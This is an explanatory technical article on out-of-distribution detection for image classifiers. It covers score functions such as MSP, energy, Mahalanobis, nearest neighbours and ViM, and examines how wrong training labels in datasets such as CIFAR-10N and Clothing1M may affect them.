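# Distance-based and gradient-based out-of-distribution detection under label noise

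## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what are noisy labels?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike anything in a machine-learning model's training data. It matters particularly for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes and have no built-in way to reject an input. Label noise means that some of the training examples are labelled with the wrong class. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, but an OOD detector usually relies on the internal values of a trained classifier, so wrong labels that harm the classifier can also harm the detector.

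### From an image to a verdict

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose someone trains a network on its 50,000 training images and then feeds it a picture from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. None of the ten classes is right, but the network still predicts one of them, because it outputs one number per class and the prediction is the class with the largest number.

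Detectors can tap the computation at several stages, so it helps to follow it through. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels of an input $x$ into a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long: the input's features. The last layer combines these features with a separate set of weights for each class, which gives $K$ raw class scores, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$ (here $K=10$). The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

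$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, and there is no eleventh entry for "none of these", so the classifier has to assign all the probability for the house number to animals and vehicles.

A detector adds the option of rejecting an input. It computes a single score from some of these quantities and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept the input as in-distribution (ID) or reject it as OOD. A post-hoc detector does this on top of a trained classifier, without retraining it. Setting the threshold doesn't require OOD examples either. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

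In this literature, "distribution" mostly means the list of classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, point out that a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. They also divide OOD test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects but of other kinds, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD images as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD images as obviously differing in visual style as well.

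ImageNet has a thousand classes, which makes the line between near-OOD and far-OOD hard to draw, so Zhang and colleagues instead group the datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet more or less by definition.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector scores five ID images and five OOD images, with higher scores meaning "more ID-like":

| Images | Scores |
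|---|---|
| ID | 11, 10, 9, 7, 4 |
| OOD | 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 |

The usual summary of detection performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that this equals the probability that a random ID example scores higher than a random OOD example. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The toy set has 25 ID–OOD pairs. The ID scores 11, 10 and 9 each exceed all five OOD scores, 7 exceeds four of them, and 4 exceeds two. The ID score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

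FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 4. It then also accepts the OOD images scoring 8, 6 and 5, so FPR95 is 60%.

If the ID image that scored 4 had scored 6.5 instead, AUROC would rise only from 84% to 92%, but FPR95 would drop from 60% to 20%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few percent of ID images, so it can change a lot when something in the training data makes a minority of ID images look strange.

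FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Liu and colleagues use the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. On the original toy scores, their definition gives 40%, while the one above gives 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, since swapping the two groups and flipping the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

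### Two reference scores: MSP and energy

The oldest baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. Taken at face value, it is a poor guide, since a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But OOD inputs still tend to score lower than ID ones, and MSP separated photographs of scenes from a CIFAR-10 classifier's ID images with an AUROC of 95%. Misclassified ID images also tend to score lower than correctly classified ones (AUROC 93%), so a low MSP can mean either an unfamiliar input or a mistake on a familiar one.

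The energy score, from Liu and colleagues, uses the logits before softmax normalises them:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a temperature parameter. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses energy as its main score for classifiers trained on noisy labels and sets $T$ to 1. Low energy indicates an ID input, so higher values of $-E(x)$ indicate more ID-like inputs.

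The house number shows what this buys. Liu and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image and ran both through a CIFAR-10 classifier. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, practically a tie. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. At $T=1$ the two scores obey the identity

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x)=E(x)+\max_k f_k(x)$$

and from it one can work out that the largest logits were about 11.2 and 7.1. In both cases the top logit towers over the rest, which is all that softmax registers. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly as they were but shifts the energy by that constant. So MSP discards the overall level of the logits, and that level is where these two images differ. Training is what makes the level informative: each step pushes up the logit of whatever class the label names, and the overall effect is lower energy on ID data.

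Liu and colleagues report that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of MSP cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD sets. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, though AUROC fell on two of the sets, SVHN and textures. Most of the improvement is therefore at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses. MSP and energy use only the logits, whereas distance-based detectors mostly compare features with those of the training data and gradient-based detectors use derivatives of a loss. This simplicity makes MSP and energy the natural baselines for the more complex detectors.

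### Kinds of label noise

Wrong labels have mundane causes. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, list human error, ambiguous data and automated labelling. To describe the result, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, use a transition matrix. Its entries

$$T_{ij}(x)=P(\tilde{Y}=j\mid Y=i,\,X=x)$$

give the probability that an image $x$ whose true class $Y$ is $i$ ends up with the recorded label $\tilde{Y}=j$. The common noise models differ in what this probability may depend on.

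Uniform noise, which many papers call symmetric, changes labels at random, regardless of the image or its true class. With noise rate $\epsilon$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\epsilon$ and changes to each of the other $K-1$ classes with probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$. At 40% noise and ten classes, a truck has a 4.4% chance of being labeled "frog" and the same chance of being labeled "automobile". People probably don't make mistakes in this pattern, but it is easy to simulate.

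Under class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Trucks can often be mislabeled as automobiles and hardly ever as frogs, but every truck has the same probability of each error. The "asymmetric" noise in many experiments is of this type. When Wei and colleagues paid crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-10, the workers swapped truck and automobile labels at a rate of roughly 25–30%, far above the rate for most other pairs.

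With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the individual image, so a blurred truck is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Real errors mostly follow this pattern. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, noticed that in clothing photographs from online shops, the hoodies wrongly listed as windbreakers or jackets tended to resemble one another. Wei and colleagues tested their crowd workers' labels statistically and also found that the errors depended on the image.

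All of these models assume that the image belongs to one of the known classes but is labelled as another. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) call this closed-set noise in *A noisy elephant in the room*, and "label noise" has that meaning here unless stated otherwise. A training image can also belong to none of the known classes, as when a web search returns an irrelevant image.

In web data, most mislabelled images can belong to none of the known classes. Albert, Ortego and colleagues, in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, checked by hand three samples of 2,000 images from mini-WebVision, a 50-class collection built from web searches. On average, 70.3% of the labels were correct, 5.3% of the images belonged to a different known class, and 24.4% belonged to none. This last group seems worse for an OOD detector than ordinary mislabelling, because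 the classifier has learned to assign out-of-distribution content to a known class.

### How common are label errors?

Estimates of label error rates have risen as people have checked more carefully. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets, then had crowd workers check the flagged labels. They found an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (sketches). The rate was 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.85% in CIFAR-100 and 5.83% in the ImageNet validation set. These figures are lower bounds because the crowd workers didn't check labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged.

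Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch and found that roughly 12% of the original labels are wrong, about double the earlier figure. In 4,150 images the objects belong to ImageNet classes other than the recorded one, and 1,886 images contain no ImageNet class at all. So about two thirds of the errors in this curated set are closed-set, compared with less than a fifth in the web sample.

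The 12% figure is somewhat uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new relabelling with an older one. The error rate is 11.1% by the new relabelling, leaving out images where the annotators were unsure, and 15.7% by the older one. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so two careful relabelling efforts disagree about as often as either finds an error. It seems safe to say that more than a tenth of the labels are wrong. For the CIFAR-10 test set, where about 50 people voted on each image, Guo puts the error rate at 0.8%.

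These figures are all for test or validation data, and Volkov and colleagues explicitly make no claim about ImageNet's training set. The best evidence for training data comes from datasets built to study noise.

### The noisy datasets

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 50,000 | 10 | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 17.23% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 50,000 | 10 | 40.21% |
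| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 | 100 | 40.20% |
| Clothing1M, doubly labelled subset | 24,637 | 14 | 38.26% |
| Animal-10N | 50,000 | 10 | 8% |
| Food-101N | 310,000 | 101 | about 20% |

CIFAR-10N is the work of Wei and colleagues. Three crowd workers labelled every CIFAR-10 training image, and the variants differ only in how they combine the answers. Aggregate takes a majority vote, Random 1 takes the first answer, and Worst takes a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers gave one. The 40% in Worst is therefore a deliberate stress test. A single worker was wrong about 17–18% of the time. (The reference labels aren't perfect either. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of images, yet all three matched the official label on only 59.79%. On the remaining half a percent they were unanimous against it, and some of those cases may well be mistakes in CIFAR-10 itself.)

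The 40% noise rate in CIFAR-100N comes from human labelling without any such selection. Each image was labelled by one worker, who first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within that group. Counting only errors in the broad group lowers the rate to 25.6%.

Clothing1M consists of a million shop photographs that Xiao and colleagues labelled automatically from keywords in the sellers' text. They also corrected 72,409 labels by hand. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use only images that have both a noisy and a clean label, so they can train two classifiers on identical pictures and attribute any difference to the labels. The CIFAR-N sets allow the same comparison.

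Most of the images in Food-101N have no recorded correct label. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *CleanNet*, gathered its food photographs from search engines and review sites and estimated that 80% of the labels are right. Results on Food-101N can show how detectors perform with a realistically messy training set, but not how they would have performed if the same images had been labelled correctly. The figure for Animal-10N, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animal, comes from the overview by Wei and colleagues.

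### The untested assumption

Published tests of OOD detectors rarely use training sets like these. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues observe that the ID data are usually MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which they describe as carefully curated and reliably annotated. Mao and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate post-hoc scores on models trained on clean data. "Reliably annotated" now seems too generous for ImageNet, where about one validation label in eight is wrong, but that error rate is still far below the 38% in Clothing1M.

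A published AUROC for a distance-based or gradient-based detector therefore usually describes its performance on a classifier trained on mostly correct labels. Someone training on sellers' keywords or one pass of crowd labels can't assume the detector will perform as well, and both research groups report that detection can get worse when the labels are noisy.

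## How do distance-based detectors work?

A distance-based detector scores a new image by how far its features lie from a stored record of the training data. To build that record, it takes the features that the trained classifier computes for the training images and stores either a summary of them, such as one average per class, or every feature vector. Only some kinds of record require the training labels, which matters when some labels are wrong.

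Below, $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector just before the classifier's last layer. Higher scores mean more ID-like inputs unless stated otherwise.

### Mahalanobis distance

Much of this literature builds on a detector that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed. Set-up takes $N$ training images $x_i$ with recorded labels $y_i$, of which $N_c$ carry the label $c$. It computes a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix that all classes share:

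$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The covariance matrix describes how features vary around their own class mean. For a new image, the detector computes the distance to every class mean, takes the smallest and flips the sign:

$$M(x)=-\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

(Strictly speaking, this is a squared distance.) The nearest class need not be the one the network predicts.

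The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the typical variation in that direction. Along the principal directions of the covariance matrix, the distance is $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $l_d$ is the deviation from the class mean in direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance there. A deviation of 3 where the variance is 9 counts the same as a deviation of 1 where the variance is 1. Directions with little variance therefore get the largest weights, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out.

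The formula follows from a model in which the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. $M(x)$ is then the log probability density of the nearest cloud, up to constants. Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect such clouds, because a classifier derived from this model has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier. They also showed that assigning test images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This accuracy is fairly weak evidence for the Gaussian model, since a nearest-mean rule can classify well even if the clouds have quite different shapes.

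On a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD set, the basic score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP, and cut FPR95 from 67.5% to 45.5%.

### Combining several layers

Lee and colleagues also proposed a multi-layer version, usually called the Mahalanobis ensemble, because early layers keep more detail about the image itself. During set-up, it computes class means and a covariance matrix at each of several depths $\ell$ of the network. The final score is a weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$, and a small logistic regression learns the weights $\alpha_\ell$ from validation images marked as ID or OOD.

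A distance-based detector can also shift every pixel of the test image slightly in the direction that raises the image's score, then score the altered image. This step uses a gradient with respect to the pixels, but the score is still a distance.

In the same CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, the ensemble alone raised AUROC to 98.4%, the pixel shift alone to 98.3%, and both together to 99.1%. A large caveat is that the validation set contained 1,000 images from each side of the ID–OOD pair under test, so the detector was tuned on the same kind of OOD image it was tested on. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) warns that ensemble weights tuned this way can be tied to the OOD data used to choose them.

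Early layers don't always help, either. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) added lower-level features to the Mahalanobis score of BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Average AUROC fell from 86.6% with the final features alone to 56%.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The basic score does worse on near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The basic score had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for MSP, which needs no set-up.

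Examining the distance one direction at a time revealed the cause of the failure. OOD images stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. ID and OOD images deviated by similar amounts in the remaining directions, but the sum still included those many terms, which obscured the useful ones.

Their remedy fits one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to the whole training set regardless of class. If $\mathrm{MD}_c$ is the distance to class $c$ and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ the distance to this overall Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is

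$$-\min_c\,\big(\mathrm{MD}_c(x)-\mathrm{MD}_0(x)\big)$$

In a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are almost identical, so the subtraction removes that direction's contribution. Ren and colleagues checked this on simulated data in which ID and OOD points differed in just one dimension. AUROC was 83.1% with the basic score and 100% with the relative one.

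On real data, the relative score raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% in the CIFAR-100 test and from 53.1% to 69.0% on genomic sequences. It beat MSP by much less, under one point on both CIFAR benchmarks and 2.5 points on the sequences. For a vision transformer that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the basic score was better (94.4% against 93.1%). They guess that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative variation.

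They also found that the basic score can get worse as training continues. On the genomic data, its AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy.

More recent papers continue to modify the basic score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, which raises average AUROC across four near-OOD comparisons from 68.8% to 79.8% on a ResNet-18. *MahaVar* (2026) also uses the variance of an image's distances to the classes, on the assumption that an ID image should be close to one class mean and much farther from the others.

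### Mahalanobis++: normalising the features

Detection performance also varies between networks, and a more accurate classifier can give a much worse detector. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, an OOD set that has been cleaned of ID images. FPR95 was 31.3% for a vision transformer with 84.5% ImageNet accuracy, but 58.2% for a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy.

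In the SwinV2 network, the Mahalanobis distance largely followed the length of the feature vectors, $\|\phi(x)\|_2$. If a class formed a Gaussian cloud in a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length, but in SwinV2 the lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors appeared in-distribution (ID) regardless of their content. Plain black or single-colour images often got past the detector because they tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

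Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length,

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2},$$

and then runs the Mahalanobis method as before, using normalised features for both set-up and scoring. It has no hyperparameters, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes.

For the SwinV2 network, normalisation alone cut FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, counting a set as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. A CLIP-pretrained transformer failed 14 sets with the original score and none after normalisation.

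Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models got slightly worse, and two of those already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts, so there was little to correct. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. FPR95 fell less for an ordinary ResNet-18, from 79.5% to 72.9%, so the detector still accepted almost three quarters of OOD images.

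### Nearest neighbours

Normalisation makes the Gaussian model fit better, but Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, had already proposed doing without the model altogether. Their set-up stores the normalised feature vector $z_i=\phi(x_i)/\|\phi(x_i)\|_2$ of every training image. For a test image with normalised features $z$, the detector sorts the stored vectors by distance and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $z_{(k)}$:

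$$r_k(x)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2,\qquad \text{score}=-r_k(x)$$

The distance $r_k$ from a test image's vector to its $k$-th nearest stored vector gives an estimate of how densely the training data fill the space around the image. With $n$ stored vectors of dimension $m$, the estimated density is proportional to $k/(n\,r_k^{\,m-1})$, so a short distance means a high density. The exponent is $m-1$ because the vectors have length 1 and therefore lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With a large $k$, a single odd training image can't make an OOD input look familiar.

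Normalising the feature vectors is essential here too. In the networks tested, ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so without normalisation two ID images could be far apart just because both vectors were long. Omitting normalisation raised FPR95 on an ImageNet network from 38.5% to about 99.5%, meaning the detector accepted nearly every OOD image as ID.

On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis was better on three of the five OOD sets, though, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%). It was much worse on the two sets of scenes, LSUN (67.7% against 18.5%) and Places365 (83.5% against 47.8%).

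### A worked example

A small example shows how the two methods can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a network computes only two features and the training set has eight images:

- Trucks: (−4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, 1), (4, −1)
- Ships: (−2, 10), (2, 10), (0, 8), (0, 12)

The trucks form two groups, perhaps because half the photographs show them from the front and half from the side. The truck mean is (0, 0) and the ship mean is (0, 10). Around these means, the squared horizontal deviations add up to 64 for trucks and 8 for ships, so the shared horizontal variance is 72/8 = 9. The vertical ones add up to 4 and 8, giving a variance of 12/8 = 1.5. The two directions are uncorrelated, so the Mahalanobis distance from a point $(a,b)$ to the truck mean is

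$$\frac{a^2}{9}+\frac{b^2}{1.5}$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, the nearest-neighbour method here uses $k=1$ and no normalisation. Each method accepts any point no farther out than its most extreme training image. For Mahalanobis, that image is a ship at (0, 8) or (0, 12), with a distance of 4/1.5 = 2.67. For nearest neighbours, it is also a ship, 2.83 away from the nearest other ship. All three test points below are closer to the trucks than to the ships.

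| Test point | Mahalanobis distance (limit 2.67) | Nearest-neighbour distance (limit 2.83) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0: accept | 4.12: reject |
| (5, 0) | 2.78: reject | 1.41: accept |
| (4, 3.5) | 9.94: reject | 2.50: accept |

The point (0, 0) lies in the gap between the two groups of trucks, so no training image looks like it. But it is also the mean of the Gaussian, where density is highest, so Mahalanobis treats it as the most typical truck possible. The point (5, 0) is just outside one of the groups, and Mahalanobis rejects it because it is far from the mean. Nearest neighbours rejects (0, 0) and accepts (5, 0), which seems clearly right.

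The Mahalanobis distance handles the last point better. Trucks vary little in the vertical direction, so a height of 3.5 is suspicious, and dividing by the small vertical variance makes the point's distance large. The nearest-neighbour detector misses the point because its distance treats all directions alike and its threshold comes from the more widely spaced ships.

### Gram matrices

A Gram detector measures how features occur together at many depths of the network. Sastry and Oore designed it to catch images whose intermediate activity doesn't match the predicted class, such as an image classified as a dog that activates the network in a way no training image of a dog did (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, 2019).

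In a convolutional network, the output of layer $\ell$ is a stack of $n_\ell$ channels, each a small map of activations. Writing each channel as one row of a matrix $F_\ell$, the Gram matrix $F_\ell F_\ell^\top$ has one entry per pair of channels, which is large when both are active in the same places. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions,

$$G_\ell^p=\left(F_\ell^{\,p}\,(F_\ell^{\,p})^\top\right)^{1/p},$$

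with powers and roots taken entry by entry. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations, and the method uses $p=1$ to 10.

During set-up, the detector records the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to each class. For a test image, it compares each entry with the range for the predicted class. If the value is outside that range, the detector divides its distance from the nearest limit by that limit to get a deviation. Values within the range have a deviation of zero. For example, if an entry ranged from 2 to 5 for training images classified as dogs, a value of 6 would add (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2 and a value of 1 would add (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The detector sums the deviations within each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average deviation on ID validation images, and adds the results across layers. A higher total means a more OOD-like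 image.

Unlike the original Mahalanobis ensemble, the method needs no OOD images for tuning. Sastry and Oore report that it generally matched or beat the best existing detectors on far-OOD images. Its use of minima and maxima is a weakness, because a single unusual training image can widen a range for its whole class.

### Simplified Hopfield Energy

Simplified Hopfield Energy (SHE) is much cheaper to compute. Zhang et al. (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization with Modern Hopfield Energy*, took the idea from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which an input has low energy if it resembles a stored pattern. In the simplified form that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe, the stored pattern $m_c$ is the mean feature vector of the training images in class $c$ that the network classifies correctly. If $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted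 class of a test image, the score is an inner product:

$$\mathrm{SHE}(x)=\phi(x)^\top m_{\hat y(x)}$$

The score is high when the features point in the same direction as the stored pattern, but also when the feature vector is long. It has no covariance matrix, so it doesn't account for how much a class normally varies. The detector compares the features only with the predicted class's pattern, so a misclassified ID image gets compared with the wrong pattern even if the right one would have fitted well.

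### Virtual-logit Matching

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), from Wang and colleagues, adds a distance term to the energy score. This term measures how far an input's features fall outside the limited set of directions in which training features mostly vary. A large value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

The method first shifts the feature space so that the last layer needs no bias term. It then finds the $D$ directions in which the training features are largest. These are the leading eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where each row of $X$ is one training image's shifted feature vector. Wang and colleagues use $D=1{,}000$ for networks with more than 1,500 features and $D=512$ otherwise. The residual, $r(x)$, is the part of a test image's feature vector that lies outside the span of these directions.

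The length of the residual and the logits are on different scales, so set-up also computes a constant $\alpha$: the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The product $\alpha\|r(x)\|$ serves as the logit of an invented extra class, "OOD", and the detector's output is the softmax probability of that class. Ranking images by that probability is the same as ranking them by

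$$\alpha\,\|r(x)\|-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

with higher values for more OOD-like images. The second term is exactly the energy $E(x)$ at $T=1$, so ViM is residual distance plus energy.

ViM's two parts, the residual and the energy, detect different kinds of OOD images. On the BiT network, with photographs of textures as the OOD set, the residual alone had an AUROC of 97.7% and energy alone 81.1%. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the residual had 76.8% and energy 84.5%. ViM beat both parts on both sets, with 98.9% on textures and 89.3% on iNaturalist, but two other detectors did better on iNaturalist, the best of them with 93.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the distance term helped less on iNaturalist because that set had the shortest average residuals of their four OOD sets.

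### Where labels enter

The recorded labels in this table are those in the training set, right or wrong.

| Detector | What set-up stores | Set-up groups images by | A new image is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Class means, shared covariance | Recorded label | Nearest class |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | Recorded label (neither for the overall part) | Nearest class, relative to all data |
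| Mahalanobis ensemble | Class means and covariance at each layer, layer weights | Recorded label | Nearest class at each layer |
| Nearest neighbours | Normalised feature vectors | Neither | The $k$-th nearest training image |
| Gram, original version | Range of each matrix entry per class | Predicted class | Predicted class |
| Gram, as tested by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | The same | Recorded label | Predicted class |
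| SHE | Mean features of correctly classified images per class | Both, which must agree | Predicted class |
| ViM | Main feature directions, scale $\alpha$ | Neither | All training data, plus all logits |

Gram has two rows because published accounts of it differ. The original algorithm groups training images by predicted class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list Gram among the six detectors that use class labels at set-up, and they compare running it on noisy training labels with running it on clean validation labels. Their results therefore apply to a version more directly exposed to wrong labels than the original.

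Their benchmark also includes two older methods that compute distance using the classifier's outputs instead of its features. OpenMax compares an image's logits with the mean logits of each class. Its set-up uses recorded labels to select correctly classified images. KL Matching compares an image's softmax probabilities with an average probability vector for each class. Wang and colleagues group the training images for KL Matching by predicted class, as is usual, so its set-up needs no labels.

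Nearest neighbours and ViM don't use labels in their set-up step, but wrong labels can still affect them indirectly because the network learned its features from labels.

### Training the features for distance: SSD+ and CIDER

All the detectors above use a trained classifier without changing it. SSD+ and CIDER are not post-hoc, because they train a network to produce features that suit a distance-based score.

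SSD+, which Sehwag and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses supervised contrastive learning. Training pulls together images with the same label and pushes apart all the others. For an image $i$ in a training batch, let $P(i)$ be the other images with the same recorded label and let $z$ be normalised vectors. The loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

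where $\tau$ is a temperature parameter. The loss is small when $i$ points in nearly the same direction as its classmates and away from everything else. After training, SSD+ fits class Gaussians to the normalised features and applies the Mahalanobis distance. It therefore uses labels twice: to decide which images belong together in training, and to compute the class means afterwards.

CIDER, from Ming and colleagues, gives each class a prototype, which is a reference direction on the sphere of normalised features. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) summarises CIDER as a compactness loss, which draws each image towards its class's prototype, and a dispersion loss, which pushes the prototypes apart. CIDER models the features with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. It scores new images using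 nearest neighbours, so labels affect the features but not the distance calculation.

Sun and colleagues tested both distance scores on CIFAR-10 with ordinary and contrastive training:

| Training | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Nearest-neighbour FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cross-entropy) | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | 16.5% (SSD+) | 11.1% |

Changing the training helped considerably more than changing the distance score. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive network ran for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. But if the labels make these features so compact, wrong labels could do more harm to a method that relies on them this heavily.

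### How good are these detectors with clean labels?

The broadest recent comparison is the one by Müller and Hein. These are averages over their 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets:

| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 38.9% |
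| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Every distance-based method in the table beats MSP and energy on average, but even the best accepts about a third of OOD images as in-distribution. The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of detector. FPR95 for Mahalanobis++ ranges from 17.7% on the best model to 52.5% on the worst.

Mahalanobis beats nearest neighbours on average on Müller and Hein's models, which have ImageNet's thousand classes. This complicates an older objection to the method. In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis did badly on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 87.4% against 54.7% for nearest neighbours. SSD+ also did poorly, at 63.2%. Sun and colleagues argued that a thousand classes and more complex data made the Gaussian assumption less viable. Their formal statistical test also showed that the features within each class weren't normally distributed.

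The two studies shared only two OOD sets, iNaturalist and textures, and used mostly different networks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But on one of Müller and Hein's models, a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, the original Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 95.5%, compared with 44.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 47.0% for nearest neighbours. At least for that network, uneven feature lengths hurt detection far more than the number of classes did. The Gaussian assumption is still not exactly right, but it seems to be a usable approximation once the features are normalised.

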